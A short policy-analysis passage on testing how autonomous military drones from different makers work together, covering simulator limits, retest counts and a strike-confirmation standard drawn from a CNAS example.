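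Shared simulators would let testers run drones from different manufacturers together thousands of times, which testing each manufacturer's drones separately cannot replace. But if the simulator treats message losses as independent when they really come in bursts, every programme that uses it will have the same error in its results. Compatibility also needs retesting if the systems keep changing. With 20 types of drone there are 190 possible pairs, and an update to one type affects 19 of them. At 300 runs per pair, each update would require 5,700 runs, not counting tests of larger groups.

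The recommendation on behaviour could help more, because a standard can limit the damage whatever the pattern of lost messages. In CNAS's example, two drones disagree about whether a vehicle is an enemy tank. A standard might allow a drone to strike only after receiving the other's assessment that the target is hostile. If the second drone classifies the vehicle as friendly, it never sends that assessment, so no pattern of losses can lead the first to strike. Lost messages could still prevent a justified strike, and the rule would not help if both drones made the same error or if someone forged a message.
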